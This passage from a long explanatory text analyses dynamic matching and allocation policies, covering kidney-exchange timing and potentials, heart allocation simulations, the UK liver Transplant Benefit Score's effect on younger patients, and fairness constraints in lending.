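Longer intervals mostly delay people who would otherwise match quickly. In the example, the third pair gets a swap in every case but waits about three days on average with daily runs and 15 with monthly runs. In the 2018 simulations, easy-to-match pairs waited about half the interval when the program could replace failed matches immediately. Hard-to-match people already wait much longer than that, so a few extra weeks make less difference to them. *Matching in Dynamic Imbalanced Markets* (2018) shows that under greedy matching, as the market grows very large, the wait for easy-to-match people shrinks to zero, while hard-to-match people still have to wait.

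Some easy-to-match pairs will leave during the delay. If pairs stay for 420 days on average and leave at a constant rate, about 3.5% of newcomers would leave before their first monthly run and 10% before their first quarterly run. Each departure can also leave a hard-to-match patient without a partner. Compatible pairs, who join to get a better match or to help others, are especially likely to leave because they can go ahead with their own transplant. Ashlagi and colleagues recommend giving them high priority for this reason.

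An exchange doesn't have to match at fixed intervals. *Longest-Queue Policies in Dynamic Matching with Abandonments* (2026) studies a policy that considers a match at each arrival and lets the newcomer wait if no good one is available. *When to Match* (2026) proposes matching once the accumulated cost of waiting reaches a set proportion of the cost of matching immediately. The designer then has to set the cost of a day's wait. If that cost is higher for children than for adults, a pool with more children will trigger a matching run sooner, and everyone else will have less time to find a better match.

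## Counting the effect of today's match on later ones

Donor hearts can't be stored for long, so an allocator has little time to wait for a better combination, but it can still consider how today's match affects later ones. Zilberstein and colleagues show why this matters with an example of two patients, one with type AB blood and one with type O. The first heart to arrive is type O and is worth 10 to the AB patient and 9 to the O patient, so a myopic policy gives it to the AB patient. The next heart is type A, which the O patient can't use. Nobody else is waiting, so that heart goes unused and the total is 10. If the O patient had received the first heart, the AB patient could have received the second, for a total of 19.

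In this example the second heart is certain to come, but a real allocator has only odds. Suppose that a patient who is passed over today has an 80% chance of getting another equally good heart if they are type AB, and a 50% chance if they are type O. Choosing the AB patient is then worth 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 14.5 on average, and choosing the O patient is worth 9 + 0.8 × 10 = 17. The allocator can reach the same decision by giving each patient a score:

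score = immediate value − potential

The potential here is what the patient can still expect after being passed over, which is 8 for the AB patient and 4.5 for the O patient. The AB patient scores 2 and the O patient scores 4.5, so the O patient gets the heart. A high potential counts against patients because they will probably lose little by waiting.

For a real list, these odds depend on who else is waiting and on the policy itself, so designers have to estimate potentials from simulations or past records.

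### Potentials in kidney exchange

An exchange could also look ahead by simulating many possible futures before each match run and choosing the plan that does best on average. Dickerson, in *Robust Dynamic Optimization with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2014), explains that this can require too many simulated futures to be practical. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2012), in *Dynamic Matching via Weighted Myopia with Application to Kidney Exchange*, proposed potentials as a method that needs less computation. The exchange does the slow computation in advance, then runs its usual algorithm with adjusted weights on the day of the match.

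Every kind of pair has its own potential. Four possible blood types for the patient and four for the donor make 16 kinds of pair, and altruistic donors add four more, so the designer needs 20 numbers. A transplant from the donor in pair a to the patient in pair b would normally count as 1. With potentials, it counts as

1 − ½(P_a + P_b)

Each pair in a cycle gives one kidney and receives one, so the two halves of its potential add up to the whole. The cycle's value is therefore the number of transplants minus the potentials of its pairs. A pair with a type AB patient and a type O donor should have a high potential because it can take part in many exchanges, and a pair with a type O patient and a type AB donor should have a low one.

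Potentials can also lead an exchange to wait, because living donors don't have to give today. Suppose an altruistic type O donor has a potential of 1.8 and the available pairs each have a potential of 0.4. A single transplant from this donor would count as 1 minus the average of the two potentials, or 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, so the exchange waits. If the first patient's own donor can give to a second patient, the second transplant adds 0.6. This brings the chain's total to 0.5, so the exchange goes ahead.

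The researchers found the potentials with a program called SMAC. It proposes a set of potentials, a simulator runs the exchange with them, and SMAC uses the final total to choose the next set. This is a black-box search, because SMAC receives only that total and none of the decisions that led to it.

### FutureMatch: experts set the goal

In 2015, John Dickerson and Tuomas Sandholm extended the method in *FutureMatch*, whose tools Freedman and colleagues later used for their simulator. Experts choose a high-level goal, and software turns it into a weight w for each possible transplant. The software then learns potentials that serve this goal and multiplies w by (1 − P_donor − P_patient), where P_donor and P_patient are the potentials of the donor's pair and the patient's pair.

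Webster (2018), in lecture slides also titled *FutureMatch*, lists three goals: the number of transplants, the number of transplants with extra weight on "marginalized" patients (here children and people with many antibodies), and the total time that transplanted kidneys last. The system estimates that time from records of 75,264 living-donor transplants between 1987 and 2013.

The design is meant to keep ends and means separate. Webster gives an example of experts confusing the two when they propose favoring highly sensitized patients, who will be hard to match later, in order to raise the total number of matches. The end here is a higher total, and favoring sensitized patients is a theory about how to achieve it, which a simulation can test. Dickerson (2018), in *Efficient, Ethical, & Fair Matching Market Design via Optimization*, also wants people to set the goal and software to handle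 the implementation, though he warns that optimization may be inflexible in ways that people find hard to understand.

Many existing weights don't make this separation. The OPTN's 2,000 points for a CPRA of 100 may compensate patients for a biological disadvantage or reflect a belief that their next chance is far off. If a designer added learned potentials to those points, the allocator would count the second reason twice.

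Webster also describes the experiments, in which the researchers drew random pools from UNOS data, 140 for each configuration, and simulated 24 weekly match runs. In pools of 500, the median difference between FutureMatch and ordinary myopic matching was three extra matches. The gain was statistically significant but small, and potentials may not be responsible for all of it.

FutureMatch also accounted for failed matches, which the myopic version ignored. If each transplant in a cycle has a 50% chance of passing the final tests, and one failure stops the whole cycle, a two-way exchange produces 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 transplants on average and a three-way exchange only 3 × 0.125 = 0.375. A myopic algorithm that ignores failures would still choose the three-way exchange. According to Dickerson's 2018 slides, only about 10% to 15% of the cycles and chains selected by UNOS led to a transplant, so accounting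 for failure could matter a great deal by itself.

Even when FutureMatch gave extra weight to marginalized patients, it was more efficient than a myopic algorithm that aimed only at efficiency. But Webster concludes that the extra weight is necessary to avoid a bias against them. This is plausible, because a sensitized patient's match is more likely to fail the laboratory tests, so an algorithm that maximizes expected transplants will discount it. Looking ahead can therefore hurt hard-to-match patients as well as help them.

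### Learning from perfect hindsight

Black-box search becomes impractical with more than a few potentials, since SMAC has to simulate the whole system for each set it tries. Zilberstein and colleagues instead learn from an algorithm that is given every heart and patient from a past period in advance. It assigns hearts to patients to maximize the total value, using each heart and each patient at most once. Without cycles and chains, this problem is easy, and a computer can solve it for a month of data in seconds.

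The solution shows, for each heart, which of the compatible patients the hindsight algorithm chose. The researchers then look for potentials that give the chosen patient the highest score. In one version, the software converts the scores Q for each heart into probabilities, and the loss for that heart is

−log( e^(Q of the chosen patient) / sum of e^Q over all compatible patients )

This is the Bradley-Terry model from the kidney survey, extended to more than two candidates. In the two-patient example, the scores without potentials are 10 and 9. The model gives the O patient, whom the hindsight algorithm would choose, a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. If the AB patient's potential rises to 2, the scores become 8 and 9, the O patient's probability rises to 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31. Training adjusts the potentials to minimize the sum of these losses over all hearts.

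The loss measures agreement with the hindsight algorithm, not life-years, so picking the wrong one of two nearly equal patients adds to the loss even though it barely changes total life-years. Zilberstein and colleagues note that the training could give more weight to decisions with more at stake. The hindsight algorithm also uses information that no policy could have, such as that an ideal heart for a certain patient will arrive on Thursday. With enough examples, the effects of such chance events should mostly average out and leave general patterns.

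The researchers had only three months of records, January to March 2019, so they created more examples by drawing patients and donors at random and giving them new arrival times. They kept the course of each patient's illness as it was. The simplest potentials depend only on the patient's blood type. The most elaborate come from a neural network with 34 inputs, including the mix of blood types on the waiting list, so a patient's potential can change from one donor heart to the next.

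### Nine months of simulated heart allocation

The researchers tested the policies on the real sequence of patients and donors from April to December 2019. They measured the value of a transplant as the predicted number of years the patient would live with that heart, minus the predicted number without it.

| Policy | Life-years gained per month | Share of hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|
| US tier rules | 1,422 | 41% |
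| Composite score with optimized weights | 2,354 | 68% |
| Myopic | 3,280 | 94.4% |
| Four blood-type potentials | 3,297 | 94.9% |
| Neural network with 34 inputs | 3,302 | 95.0% |
| Perfect hindsight | 3,475 | 100% |

Zilberstein and colleagues' best policy reaches 95% of the hindsight total, which is why they call it near-optimal, and the myopic policy reaches 94.4%. Using potentials adds 22 life-years a month, or 0.7%, to the myopic policy's total, which closes about a ninth of its gap with perfect hindsight. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap a policy could close without knowing the future.

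The network beat the myopic policy in all nine months, but by a small margin of 2 to 40 life-years. A policy that uses four numbers, one for each blood type, can achieve three-quarters of this gain, and a committee could print those numbers in its rules.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Anagnostides and colleagues used SMAC to find a bonus for each blood type. A bonus works like a potential with the sign reversed. The bonuses added 31 life-years a month over the same nine months, or 1.6%, although the policy did slightly worse than the myopic one in November.

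Looking ahead nearly doubles the total in the two-patient example, mostly because it avoids wasting the second heart. On a real list, someone else can usually use that heart, so looking ahead adds little. Suppose a type A patient who would gain 8.5 from either heart is also waiting. The myopic policy still gives the first heart to the AB patient, but the second now goes to the type A patient, for a total of 18.5. The best plan still gives the first heart to the O patient and the second to the AB patient, for a total of 19. Looking ahead now adds only 0.5 instead of 9, but it still determines whether the O patient or the type A patient goes without a heart.

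The same may be true of the 22 life-years. They could come from two or three hearts a month that would otherwise have done almost no good, or from 22 hearts that each went to a patient who gained one year more than the person who would otherwise have received it. In the second case, 22 people a month would lose a heart to somebody else, and the total would change by less than 1%. A committee that sees only the totals can't tell which has happened.

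### What the large gaps measure

The differences between the first three rows of the table are more than 40 times as large as the gain from potentials, but they are harder to interpret. The simulator uses its survival predictions to calculate the life-years each policy gains. The myopic and potential-based policies use those same predictions to choose patients, while the tier rules and the composite score don't.

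This gives policies that use the predictions an advantage even where the predictions are wrong. If 100 patients would each gain exactly five years from a heart, and the predictions have a standard error of two years, the highest prediction would be about ten years on average. A policy that picks the patient with the highest prediction would get credit for about ten years, while one that ignores the predictions would get credit for five on average, even though either transplant would add five years.

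The predictions are far from exact. Anagnostides and colleagues' version of the survival model put two transplant recipients in the right order 60% of the time, where a coin toss would get 50%. For patients waiting without a transplant, the figure was 73%. The totals also depend heavily on how the simulator measures survival. The same myopic rule, over the same nine months and with the same distance limit, gained 1,954 life-years a month in the earlier simulator and 3,280 in the later one, a gap about 60 times as large as the effect of the potentials. One difference between the simulators is that the earlier one used median survival and the later one used expected survival.

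The composite score might also do better with different attributes. Zilberstein and colleagues used the attributes that the OPTN had published for hearts and optimized the weights themselves, because no official weights existed yet. Black-box search found weights that yielded only 1,688 life-years a month, compared with 2,354 for weights that imitated the hindsight algorithm. But the attributes did not include the predicted gain from the transplant. A composite score that included it could copy the myopic policy exactly by giving every other attribute a weight of zero. The comparison is therefore evidence for using survival predictions, but only weak evidence against weighted scores in general.

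The tier rules also had a different aim, mainly to prevent deaths among the sickest patients. They are the only policy in the table that transplants a heart even when the model predicts no benefit. Finally, the simulator assumes that hospitals accept every offer, but real hospitals decline some.

### Blood type under every policy

Patients with type AB blood had the highest transplant rate under every policy compared, and those with type O had the lowest rate and the highest risk of death. The AB advantage was greatest under the composite score, which cut deaths among AB patients but raised death rates for types A and B. The potential-based policies evened out the differences between A, B and AB, but type O patients still fared worse, even though the example used to motivate potentials involves saving a heart for a type O patient.

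Part of the reason is biological, as it is for kidneys and lungs, but the policy's goal also matters. In the three-patient example, suppose the type A patient would gain 9.5 life-years instead of 8.5. The best plan is then to give the two hearts to the AB and A patients, for a total of 19.5, and the O patient gets nothing. Even perfect foresight wouldn't help the O patient, because the goal is to maximize total life-years regardless of who receives them. Potentials protect hard-to-match patients only to the extent that doing so raises that total.

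If a committee wants to protect disadvantaged groups further, it has to include that protection in the goal. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest two ways to do this but haven't tested either. One is to raise the value of transplants for these groups before training, and the other is to add a fairness requirement to the hindsight algorithm so that training fits the potentials to a fairer plan.

### Stated weights and working weights

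Potentials can also lead an observer to misread an allocator's values. Suppose a committee gives children a weight of 2 and adults a weight of 1 in an exchange that uses FutureMatch's formula, and a child and an adult could both use the same kidney. The two potentials add up to 0.6 for the child's transplant and 0.1 for the adult's. The formula multiplies each weight by 1 minus that sum, which gives 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for the child and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the adult, so the adult gets the kidney. Someone who saw only this decision would infer that the system prefers adults, when its choice may best serve a goal that counts children double.

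Whether this is acceptable depends partly on why the child's potential is high. For hearts, a high potential means the patient can probably get another heart, or do well without one for a while. In kidney exchange, it measures the pair's future value to the whole exchange. If the child's own donor is type O, the pair may have a high potential because that donor could help a hard-to-match patient next month, in which case the child would be waiting for someone else's benefit.

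People who hold the treatment view of weights will object that the committee promised to put children first and the exchange has broken that promise. On the outcome view, the promise was that children would do better over time, and a myopic algorithm could also break it by using up matches that other children will need. Both positions have some merit, but someone still has to wait even if the allocator ignores the future. In the heart example with uncertain odds, the myopic choice leaves the O patient with a 50% chance of missing out, while the other choice leaves the AB patient with a 20% chance.

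A committee that adopts potentials should publish them alongside its weights and be able to explain what each one is for. This is easy with four blood-type numbers but much harder with the 34-input network, which could reverse the order of two patients because the rest of the list has changed. In these simulations, the network's extra complexity gained about five life-years a month.

Potentials also go out of date. If the committee doubles the weight on children, any resource that a child could use later becomes more valuable, and the old potentials no longer fit the new goal. A change in who joins the list or how long they survive has a similar effect. Potentials trained on three months of 2019 worked for the following nine, but a new rule can change a list quickly, as the lung reforms showed.

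### When greedy matching is enough

Some theorists argue that a well-designed system hardly needs to give up value now to gain more later. *Dynamic matching*, a Stanford thesis, studies simple greedy and batching policies that stay close to the highest possible total at every point in time, and concludes that the tension between short- and long-term efficiency is "essentially moot". Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge related results by Kerimov, Ashlagi and Gurvich, who prove that carefully designed greedy policies can be near-optimal.

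"Greedy" has a special meaning in those results. The designer first works out a long-run plan from the average arrival rates, then forbids every kind of match the plan never uses. The greedy policy then makes any allowed match as soon as it can.

For example, suppose five type O hearts and five type A hearts arrive each month, along with four AB patients and more than five O patients. A transplant is worth 10 to an AB patient and 9 to an O patient, as before. Under a myopic policy, AB patients take whichever heart comes next, so about two a month take a type O heart. That leaves three for O patients, and the monthly total is 4 × 10 + 3 × 9 = 67. The long-run plan gives type A hearts to the AB patients and all the type O hearts to O patients, for a total of 4 × 10 + 5 × 9 = 85. A greedy policy produces the same matches if it forbids AB patients from taking type O hearts. It needs no potentials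 because the ban already saves those hearts for later O patients.

The theory requires that arrival rates be steady enough to plan around and that people stay until they are matched. The plan also needs some slack, so that a small change in arrivals doesn't change which matches it uses. In the example, if arrivals are random, AB patients wait about five days on average under the myopic policy and a month under the ban. If only 4.1 type A hearts arrived each month instead of five, AB patients would wait ten months under the ban. With fewer than four, the ban would be a mistake, because some AB patients would need type O hearts.

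The second condition is the hardest to meet in medicine. The comparison of 85 with 67 assumes that no AB patient dies during the longer wait. Kerimov and his co-authors also find that a short delay between match runs may be necessary to get close to the best total in exchanges with three-way cycles or chains.

The argument for greedy matching is simpler when everyone is alike. *Efficient Dynamic Barter Exchange* (2017) models a market where any person's item suits any other person with the same probability, and the aim is to minimize the average wait. Letting people accumulate adds more waiting than it saves. Because no group is harder to match, the allocator has no reason to save a resource for anyone in particular.

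Before building anything, a designer can estimate how much looking ahead might help by running a hindsight algorithm on past records and comparing its results with those of the myopic policy. The difference, about 6% for hearts, is the most that any set of potentials could add on that goal. The designer should also compare which people each policy leaves on the waiting list, since these can differ even when the totals are almost the same.

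## Choosing how many years of benefit to count

Potentials correct an allocator that ignores later matches. An allocator can also ignore a single patient's later years, if it counts only a few years of benefit. The number of years it counts is the benefit horizon. For most adults who need a liver in the United Kingdom, the horizon is five years, and patient groups have objected since 2015 that this disadvantages younger people.

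### The Transplant Benefit Score

Before 2018, donated livers went to regional transplant centers, which chose among their own patients by need. The National Liver Offering Scheme then created a national ranking for most adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. The scheme covers livers from donors who died by brain-death criteria. Emergencies and a few other groups come first. The allocator then calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each compatible patient and offers the liver to the patient with the highest score.

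NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021, defines the score as

score = M2 − M1

where M2 is the patient's predicted survival over five years with that particular liver, and M1 is predicted survival over five years on the list. Both are in days. Each is the sum of the patient's predicted chances of being alive on each of the next 1,826 days, so a day with a 90% chance counts as 0.9. Every day after the 1,826th counts as zero.

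According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group that recommended this method in 2014 wanted the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient registers. On a web page also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the service says it expects the scheme to increase the life-years gained from transplanted livers.

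The cap leaves M2 little room to vary. Doctors list only patients they expect to live at least five years after a transplant, according to the British Liver Trust's patient guide. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of recipients survive that long, so M2 is around 4.5 years for most patients. M2 therefore has a small effective weight, and M1 determines most of the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although the main argument for it was that it would also count survival after the transplant.

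### How a cap can reverse the order

Suppose two patients, both invented, are compatible with the same liver.

| | Patient A, aged 30 | Patient B, aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive out of the next five, with the liver | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Years alive out of the next five, on the list | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| **Gain over five years** | **0.8** | **2.7** |
| Remaining life with the liver | 30 | 12 |
| Remaining life on the list | 6 | 1.5 |
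| **Gain over a lifetime** | **24** | **10.5** |

The five-year score gives the liver to B, although A would gain more than twice as many years from it.

A slightly longer horizon wouldn't change this. We can estimate the gains for horizons between five years and a lifetime by assuming that each patient's yearly risk of death is constant and produces the lifetime averages in the table. This assumption slightly changes the five-year gains, to 1.2 years for A and 2.6 for B. With a ten-year horizon, B still gains more than A (5.3 years compared with 3.6), and A overtakes B only when the horizon reaches about 18 years.

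The lifetime figures also exaggerate what A loses by being passed over, because A has longer to wait for another liver. If B has a 30% chance of getting another liver in time, giving this one to B produces more total lifetime years whenever A's chance is above about 69%. A lifetime score could fail to account for later matches, and a five-year score can sometimes lead to the better choice by accident.

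### What the score does to younger patients

Attia, Webb and colleagues measured the effect of age in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), a study that seven patient groups quote in their joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They started from the ages and blood results of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Edinburgh transplant unit assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers added representative synthetic data and calculated everyone's score. These are the medians:

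| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD, the British scale) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, within five years | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Two other standard severity scales also showed no difference between the age groups. Yet some older patients could reach a score that would probably bring an offer while still too well to join the list, which requires a UKELD of 49. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to reach such a score.

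Nearly all of the gap in scores comes from predicted survival on the waiting list, which differs by 598 days, while predicted survival after a transplant differs by 26 days. Even if the typical younger patient were certain to live five years after a transplant, the score would rise only to 1,826 − 861 = 965.

These scores were calculated, not taken from records of who received livers. But Attia and colleagues also report that livers shifted from younger to older patients after the scheme began. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites health service figures obtained by the BBC, in which younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

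Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, went further, telling the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes. This shows that Trivedi's claim was too strong, but it doesn't rebut the milder complaint, because 133 could be many or few depending on how many people of that age were waiting.

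### Separating the cap from the survival model

The cap excludes any benefit after five years. Separately, the survival model predicts that older patients will die sooner on the list than equally ill younger ones. In the invented example, B ranks first only when both effects are present. A leads if benefit is counted over a lifetime, even though B would die much sooner without the liver. If the cap stays but the model predicts 2.75 years on the list for both patients, A leads by 2.05 to 1.45.

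Among patients in the Edinburgh study, M2 hardly differs between the two age groups, so the groups would be almost equal if their predicted survival on the waiting list were the same. Taking age out of the waiting-list model would therefore remove most of older patients' advantage. Giving younger patients credit for the decades they stand to gain would still require a longer horizon.

Whether age belongs in the waiting-list model is partly a factual question. UKELD uses only a few blood markers, and older people may well die sooner at the same UKELD. If they do, a score meant to prevent deaths on the list should account for age. But the data behind M1 are weak. Few patients are still waiting after two years, so the statisticians replaced the observed survival curve with a "simulated" one based on other registries and existing knowledge. Most of the five-year prediction therefore depends on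 years for which the British list has little data.

Transplants cause a second problem. A patient's record of survival on the waiting list stops when they receive a liver, and patients tended to receive one when they were at high risk of dying. A model that ignores this will overestimate how long people survive without a transplant. The original model compensated by giving some patients' records extra weight, but the statisticians did not use these weights when they selected factors for the 2022 update. If doctors under the old system tended to give younger patients a liver just as they became critically ill, the model could underestimate the risk to younger patients in particular. Attia and colleagues also warn that biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions of benefit inaccurate.

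Such errors are hard to find by reading the model's coefficients. In the version for patients without cancer that was in use until October 2022, age had a hazard ratio of 0.85, which on its own would mean that older patients die at a lower rate. NHS Blood and Transplant warns against reading a ratio this way if the factor also interacts with others. For example, if each extra point on a blood test multiplied the ratio for age by 1.1, the ratio would be 0.85 for a patient with zero points and 1.24 for a patient with four.

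An earlier fault was equally hard to see because the scheme uses separate models for patients with and without cancer, and neither looked wrong by itself. Narayanan and colleagues describe how changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer" could increase predicted survival on the waiting list. In the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score, which led to the 2022 update. Designers can find this kind of error by entering the same patient repeatedly and changing one fact each time, such as age.

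### The case for the scheme

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues tested the score on registrations they had not used to build the models. They simulated allocation by M1 alone, by M2 alone and by the difference between them, and selected the difference because it gave the best results on deaths and life-years. After the scheme began, deaths on the list fell significantly and patients survived significantly longer from the day they joined, while survival after transplant did not get worse. Attia and colleagues add that death rates on the list became equal across age groups.

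These are achievements if the goal is to prevent deaths on the list. They are weaker evidence about life-years, because they come from the scheme's first few years and can't include the later decades that the cap excludes. Equal death rates also don't imply equal losses. In the invented example, A would lose 24 years by dying on the list, and B would lose 10.5. The score may not explain all of the improvement either, since the lists changed from regional to national at the same time, which would have helped very sick patients in regions with few livers.

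The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. Since then the share has ranged from 6% to 12%, over a period that includes the pandemic. The age mix of people receiving these livers also showed a statistically significant change between periods, while the median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56. The significance test detects any change in the mix, including one that favors the young, so by itself it doesn't confirm a shift toward older patients.

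Over those 90 months there were about 76 transplants for every 100 people who joined the list. In the earlier list model, priority at that level of supply affects waiting times more than it affects the chance of a transplant. This could explain why death rates evened out while younger patients still waited longer. Waiting itself also does harm. One patient in the PSC Support statement, who was 39 at transplant, waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year.

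The designers chose five years because those data were readily available and longer follow-up was not. Predictions for 20 years ahead are less reliable, partly because treatment will change. But a five-year cap replaces those predictions with the assumption that the gain after five years is zero, which is almost certainly wrong for a 30-year-old. Most of the extra information needed would also be about survival after a transplant, where follow-up gets longer every year. In the example, moving from five years to a lifetime adds 25.2 years to A's survival with the liver and only 2 to A's survival without it.

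Discounting reduces the weight of distant years more gradually than a cap does. If each year counts for a fixed percentage less than the one before, and the yearly risks of death are constant as above, A ranks first at any discount rate below about 8%. To rank B first, a committee would have to defend a high discount rate openly, whereas a five-year cap can look like a technical detail.

A long horizon also raises a moral objection because it lowers the priority of anyone with a short life expectancy, including people with a disability or a second illness that shortens life. A committee could reasonably reject a long horizon for this reason and rank patients by need instead. It should then describe the score as a measure of need and not promise to maximize life-years.

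### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant spent much of 2025 reviewing the scheme. In April, the seven patient groups asked the organisation to count more of the years beyond the cap, reconsider the weight on age, include quality of life and publish a peer-reviewed account of the calculation.

The draft recommendations, which patients and charities heard in September, instead proposed a score based on need, according to PSC Support's response, *NLOS*. PSC Support is a charity for people with a bile duct disease, many of whom are diagnosed in their twenties or thirties. The score would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD, and would not use age as an "unadjusted" variable. Patients could appeal, and could calculate their own scores with a public tool.

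A score based purely on need has no M2, so no one has to choose how many years to count after a transplant. Younger patients would no longer lose priority because of their age alone, but they would still get no credit for being likely to live longer, so A and B would tie if they were equally ill by the new measure.

Counting quality of life could raise or lower a patient's priority, depending on how the score counts it. Narayanan and colleagues point out that adjusting life-years for quality tends to lower the priority of disabled people, because each year they gain counts for less. PSC Support wants the score to include patients' quality of life while they wait, which would raise the priority of those with the worst symptoms.

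The charity also wants doctors to keep control of livers from donors who died when their hearts stopped. These livers, about a quarter of those transplanted since 2018, go to the nearest center, and doctors there have used some of them to help patients whom the national score disadvantages. Any study that counts all liver transplants will therefore understate the score's effect on recipients' ages.

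The policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranks patients by transplant benefit. In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026, Derek Manas, the service's medical director for transplantation, announced that the review was complete. Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the Edinburgh study, and Lisa Mumford will lead its implementation. Manas gave no date for a new score. PSC Support had already complained that the service still hadn't made some changes to the current score that its advisers had agreed to more than five years earlier.

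## Adding fairness constraints to repeated decisions

The patient groups who objected to the liver score wanted to change what it counts. A designer can instead leave the score alone and add a fairness constraint, a rule that some statistic must be equal across groups at each decision. Most research on these constraints concerns lending, where a loan raises the borrower's credit score if they repay it and lowers it if they default. Approving two groups at equal rates today can therefore widen or narrow the gap between their credit scores over a few years.

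### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) compares a lender who simply maximizes profit with lenders who do so under one of two constraints. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay (the true positive rate).

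Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 80 people in group B would repay but only 50 in group A would. The lender approves 60 people from B, 56 of whom would repay, so the true positive rate is 56/80, or 70%. Under demographic parity, the lender must also approve 60 people from A, at least ten of whom will default. Under equal opportunity, the lender must approve 35 of the 50 people in A who would repay.

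The lender can't know in advance who will repay, so it has to estimate the likelihood from credit scores. Meeting either constraint usually requires a different cutoff score for each group, and Liu and colleagues note that such cutoffs may face legal challenges.

### The outcome curve

In the paper's main example, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is

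75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

Suppose a loan raises the borrower's credit score on average only if the probability of repayment, p, is above 2/3. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan has an expected profit proportional to p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. Loans to people with p between 2/3 and 0.8 therefore help the borrower on average but lose money, so a profit-maximizing lender refuses them. A fairness constraint can help borrowers by making the lender grant these loans, but it can also lead to loans to people with p below 2/3, which lower their scores on average.

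Liu and colleagues plot the change in a group's mean score against its approval rate and call the result the outcome curve. The table shows one for an invented group A, which has 100 members in five equal bands. The lender approves the safest people first, and anyone refused keeps the same score.

| Share of group approved | Repayment chance in the last band approved | Expected change per loan in that band | Change in the group's mean score |
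|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12.0 |
| 60% | 60% | −15 | +9.0 |
| 80% | 50% | −37.5 | +1.5 |
| 100% | 40% | −60 | −10.5 |

An unconstrained lender approves 20% of the group, and the group's mean score rises by 10.5 points. The rise is largest at an approval rate of 40%, beyond which the next applicant's chance of repaying falls below 2/3. Approval rates between 20% and 50% are better for the group than no constraint. Above 50%, the mean still rises, but by less than 10.5 points, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 82.5% the mean doesn't change, and beyond that it falls, which they call active harm. So a loan to someone with less than a 2/3 chance of repaying hurts that person on average, but the group is worse off than without a constraint only when these losses outweigh the gains from loans to people whose chance is between 2/3 and 0.8.

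Profit-seeking alone can't cause a decline in this model as long as the lender loses more than twice as much from a default as it gains from a repaid loan, because the borrower's ratio of loss to gain is 2. A lender that charged enough interest to gain at least as much from a repaid loan as it lost from a default would lend to anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, including people whom the loan would hurt on average.

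### When a constraint helps the group

Group A's position on its curve under a constraint depends partly on group B. Suppose 90% of group B have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. Without a constraint, the lender approves 90% of B and 20% of A. The next table shows the most profitable way to satisfy each constraint. Each cell gives A's approval rate and the change in A's mean score.

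| Members of B per member of A | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20%, +10.5 | 20%, +10.5 |
| 1.5 | 40%, +12.0 | 40%, +12.0 |
| 2.5 | 60%, +9.0 | 60%, +9.0 |
| 3.5 | 80%, +1.5 | 60%, +9.0 |
| 5 | 90%, −4.5 | 80%, +1.5 |
| 10 | 90%, −4.5 | 91%, −5.1 |

Demographic parity can help A, leave it unaffected or lower its scores depending on the groups' relative sizes, even if the mix of borrowers within each group stays the same. When A is the larger group, the lender achieves parity by cutting B's approvals from 90% to 20%, which leaves A unaffected. When B is five times as large as A, an extra loan to someone in A with a 40% chance of repaying loses the lender 2 units on average. But it also permits five more loans to B, which earn 0.5 units each, so the lender makes the loan. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, a small disadvantaged group is the most exposed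 to such overlending.

Equal opportunity is often the safer constraint for A in this example, though not in the last row. Liu and colleagues also found cases where each constraint was safer, and concluded that neither is safer in general.

Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and A is the disadvantaged one. In A, 40 people have a 90% chance of repaying and 60 have a 10% chance. In B, 60 people have a 90% chance and 40 have a 70% chance. An unconstrained lender approves 40% of A and 60% of B, which includes 86% of the people in A who would repay but only 66% of those in B. The cheapest way to equalize these last two rates is to cut A's approvals to about 31%. This can happen when repayment chances vary widely within the disadvantaged group, because nearly all of the people who would repay are then easy to identify.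 Demographic parity never reduces lending to a group that starts with the lower approval rate.

The case for a constraint is stronger if the lender underestimates one group's ability to repay. The lender then refuses more people who would have benefited, so increasing approvals is less likely to go too far.

### The credit-score experiment

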